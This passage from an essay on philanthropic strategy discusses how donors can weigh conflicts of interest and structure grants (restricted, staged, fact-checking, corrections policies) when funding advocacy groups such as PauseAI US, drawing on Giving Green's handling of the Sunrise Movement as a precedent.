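Friendship can bias people too. Dickens had friends at METR and Palisade, and said he might have ranked Palisade third instead of fourth if he hadn't tried to resist that bias. Mowshowitz's top choice was Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong, and he disclosed long-standing relationships with everyone involved. Critics can have interests as well. Samin was raising money for his own fund when he advised Dickens against PauseAI US. Disclosure doesn't remove these biases, but donors can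 use it to decide which opinions to check with someone else.

Donors can ask an adviser about its connections to nonprofits that might receive grants, because advisers sometimes discover a conflict of interest too late. Giving Green asked an outside expert to review a report, then found that the expert sat on the advisory board of a nonprofit that later received one of its grants. The report discussed no individual group, and the conflict wasn't financial. Giving Green now asks reviewers about such connections beforehand.

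### A precedent from climate giving

Climate donors had a very similar argument several years earlier over the Sunrise Movement, a youth group that campaigns for ambitious climate laws in the United States. In 2020 Giving Green recommended both the movement's charitable arm, the Sunrise Movement Education Fund, which it called a "High-Potential" group, and the Clean Air Task Force, which works quietly with politicians of both parties. It did not rank the two because it thought any comparison would be too uncertain to mean much.

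Alex Lawsen (2021), in *Why I'm concerned about Giving Green*, argued that it should have tried. Sunrise's strategy was to polarise the debate, which might help while Democrats narrowly controlled Congress but could destroy the cross-party agreement that the Clean Air Task Force needed. Sunrise had also opposed nuclear power and carbon capture. Lawsen also doubted that Sunrise needed the money. Its revenue had grown almost tenfold between 2015 and 2018 and then quadrupled in a year, yet Giving Green had called climate activism neglected using figures from 2011 to 2015.

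Giving Green replied that any charity might do harm, so that possibility was not enough to rule one out. Lawsen agreed, but thought harm was much more likely from Sunrise than from the Clean Air Task Force, which made Sunrise the worse choice even if its possible benefits were just as great. The head of Founders Pledge's climate work sided with Lawsen, objecting that Giving Green had implied its two analyses were equally rigorous when the one of Sunrise was weaker.

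#### What did Giving Green do next?

Giving Green built a model of how much activism had affected climate bills, and by late 2021 it had dropped Sunrise from its list. In its 2021 update, Giving Green explained that Sunrise had not settled its plans beyond 2021 and that nobody could say how much more money the group could use well. It did not accept that Sunrise was dangerous.

The update called the chance that progressive activism does harm "negligible", arguing that activism would have to damage bills with support from both parties, and that those bills would have to cut emissions a great deal. It described both conditions as unlikely, with less certainty about the second. But the chance that both hold may not be negligible. If each had a 30% chance and they were independent, both would hold 9% of the time, which is close to the chance of harm that changed the donor's decision in the earlier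 example. The argument also leaves out other ways activism could do harm, such as blocking nuclear power stations.

Giving Green later conceded that its gifts to Sunrise in 2020 and 2021 were not among the best available. Sunrise's staff had told Giving Green that the pandemic made organising harder and that they had spent much of their time on a new strategy. Giving Green said it was reasonable to see the original decision as a mistake, because critics had predicted at the time that Sunrise would be less effective after the 2020 election. It still rejects the claim that the risk of harm was unacceptable. It thinks Sunrise's earlier work helped make climate a priority for Democrats, who passed a major climate law in 2022 without any Republican votes.

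That law is good evidence that Sunrise's strategy could work, but it does not refute Lawsen, who had warned about the medium term. A law that one party passes alone is an obvious target when the other party takes power. The two sides never settled how likely Sunrise was to do harm. Giving Green changed its advice because of what the next gift would pay for, which it could judge more easily.

A donor can ask PauseAI US that question too, and may well get a different answer. Sunrise had grown enormously and had no clear plan for new money, while PauseAI US has three staff and a small budget. The precedent is therefore a reason to ask PauseAI US for next year's plan before spending weeks studying the chance of a backlash, but not a reason to refuse it.

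### What are the options between yes and no?

Sunrise's other funders responded to the same period with different kinds of grants. The Hewlett Foundation's *Sunrise Movement Education Fund* describes a $50,000 grant in October 2021 to develop leaders and improve how the group worked internally. The Packard Foundation gave $1.1 million for general support in 2020 and $45,000 the next year for outside help with internal conversations. The MacArthur Foundation gave $500,000 over two years in 2021, and later renewed its general support to help Sunrise through "a period of transition". None of them explains whether doubts about Sunrise affected the form of the grant, but the examples show that a donor can fund specific internal improvements as well as give general support.

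#### Restricted grants

A donor who likes a group's volunteer training but dislikes its publicity can restrict a gift to training. The restriction matters only if the gift is larger than what the group would have spent on training anyway. Suppose a group plans to spend $30,000 of its general funds on training and then receives a $50,000 gift restricted to training. It must spend at least $20,000 more on training than it had planned, but it can move the original $30,000 to publicity. The donor should therefore ask for the budget with and without the gift. Restrictions also add bookkeeping and limit the group's freedom, which may leave it unable to pay an unexpected bill.

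#### Staged grants

A donor can also pay half the grant now and the rest after checking how the group used the first half. The group in the earlier example had a 10% chance of doing 60 units of harm, and its expected impact of 4 units fell short of the alternative's 5. Suppose a check halfway through lets the donor stop some bad campaigns, so the chance of harm falls to 7%.

| Gift | Chance of success | Chance of harm | Expected impact |
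|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 10% | 10% | 10 − 6 = 4 |
| Staged, and the group works as well as before | 10% | 7% | 10 − 4.2 = 5.8 |
| Staged, but the group loses a good organiser who wants a secure job | 9% | 7% | 9 − 4.2 = 4.8 |

Paying in stages makes the group a better choice than the alternative, but losing one organiser is enough to reverse that. Even careful funders find it hard to keep to a schedule. After a $10 million donation in 2024, Giving Green and the partner that handled its payments planned to send grants in December and early the next year. Checking the many groups took longer than expected, and many received their money only in May 2025. Giving Green thinks the delay probably made it hard for some of them to plan. A group as short of money as PauseAI US was in late 2024 could close while waiting for a second payment. The donor should agree the date and the test in advance,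 and make the first payment large enough to cover salaries until then.

#### Paying for checks

A donor worried about accuracy can pay someone to check a group's announcements. A freelance fact-checker who charged $75 an hour and spent three hours on each of 40 announcements a year would cost $9,000, or about 2% of PauseAI US's projected budget. The checker should be someone who doesn't already know the story, unlike the volunteers who proofread the 2024 flyer. The main drawback is that a group may have to wait a day to respond to the news. Checking also has little effect if the group can ignore the advice, so the donor might ask the group to record each time it does.

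A lawyer's advice costs more per hour but can prevent larger losses, such as those from breaching the limits on lobbying by charities. However, a lawyer may tell a group to cut every sentence that could annoy a company. A donor who pays for legal advice should make clear that its purpose is to keep the group within the law and that the group may still criticise anyone it likes.

#### A corrections policy

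A donor can easily ask a group to publish its corrections. Giving Green's list of its own mistakes is a good model because it explains what happened in each case, why it was wrong and what has changed. The list includes embarrassing cases, such as publishing fundraising figures that groups thought they had shared in confidence. It also shows that a correction may not last. Giving Green removed an appendix after complaints but found it back online in 2024, probably because of an error while updating the website.

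Such a list contains only the mistakes a group admits, and opponents can quote from it. A donor can test the policy by reporting a small, well-documented error and seeing how long the group takes to fix it.

#### A sister organisation

A donor who distrusts the staff of PauseAI US can fund PauseAI Global instead, as Samin suggested, but the groups do different work in different countries. Dickens preferred PauseAI US because most of the leading AI companies are in the United States. An American donor who switches would generally lose the tax deduction. A scandal at one group could still hurt the other because they share a name.

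When Giving Green stopped recommending Sunrise, it suggested an umbrella body, the Green New Deal Network, to people who still wanted to support progressive activism. It recommended the network only for gifts of about $20,000 or more, and had not vetted all the groups in the coalition. The network also passes money on, so a donor who uses such a body to avoid one group should ask which groups will receive the money.

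#### Pooling judgement

Donors can share the work of checking. Five people who each examine two groups can cover ten, and each group is more likely to get a few hours of attention. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz encourages donors, especially employees of AI companies, to compare notes with people they trust, but worries about leaving too many decisions to large institutions. Donors who compare notes should write down their own estimates first, so that they don't all adopt the most confident person's mistake. Comparing estimates also gives some protection against the unilateralist's curse.

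Pooling takes time, and a group of wealthy donors will attract people who want their money. Mowshowitz thinks this can damage friendships and make conversation less honest. The donors could ask one member to receive all applications, or keep their membership private.

### Can caution make a group behave worse?

If a donor with doubts gives less, the group may run short of money and take more risks. In early 2024 Elmore was handling PauseAI US's publicity almost alone, and had to rush the correction to its flyer. A group about to run out of money has good reason to put off hiring a second person to check its work, and to choose whichever campaign will bring in donations soonest. If two donors each give half of what a group needs for a safe campaign, they may end up funding a careless one.

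Mowshowitz argues that repeated fundraising distracts people and leads them to choose projects that are easy to explain to funders. He also criticises donors who help only if an important project would otherwise collapse, because this rewards groups for putting their best work in danger and punishes those that save money. He recommends unconditional grants to people who have earned trust, including grants that reward past work. Anonymous donors support his own writing in this way, so he has seen the advantages first-hand and has a reason to stress them.

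His advice is for donors who are already confident in the recipient. A donor who suspects a group of dishonesty should not give it unconditional money just to relieve the pressure on it. But if the donor worries that the group is careless, one adequate grant that covers a fact-checker may be safer than three small ones that don't. Paying for good work after it is done would avoid the risk of funding a bad campaign, though only a group with savings can wait for the money.

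A donor who refuses can still tell the group why. The former head of the Center for AI Policy says he never learned how many meetings, press mentions or edits to bills its funders expected for $2 million. If he had known in 2023, he might have turned the work down or changed the group's plans to meet those expectations. Writing down the reasons for a refusal takes perhaps half an hour and may lead to an argument, but the group learns what it could fix before it asks again.
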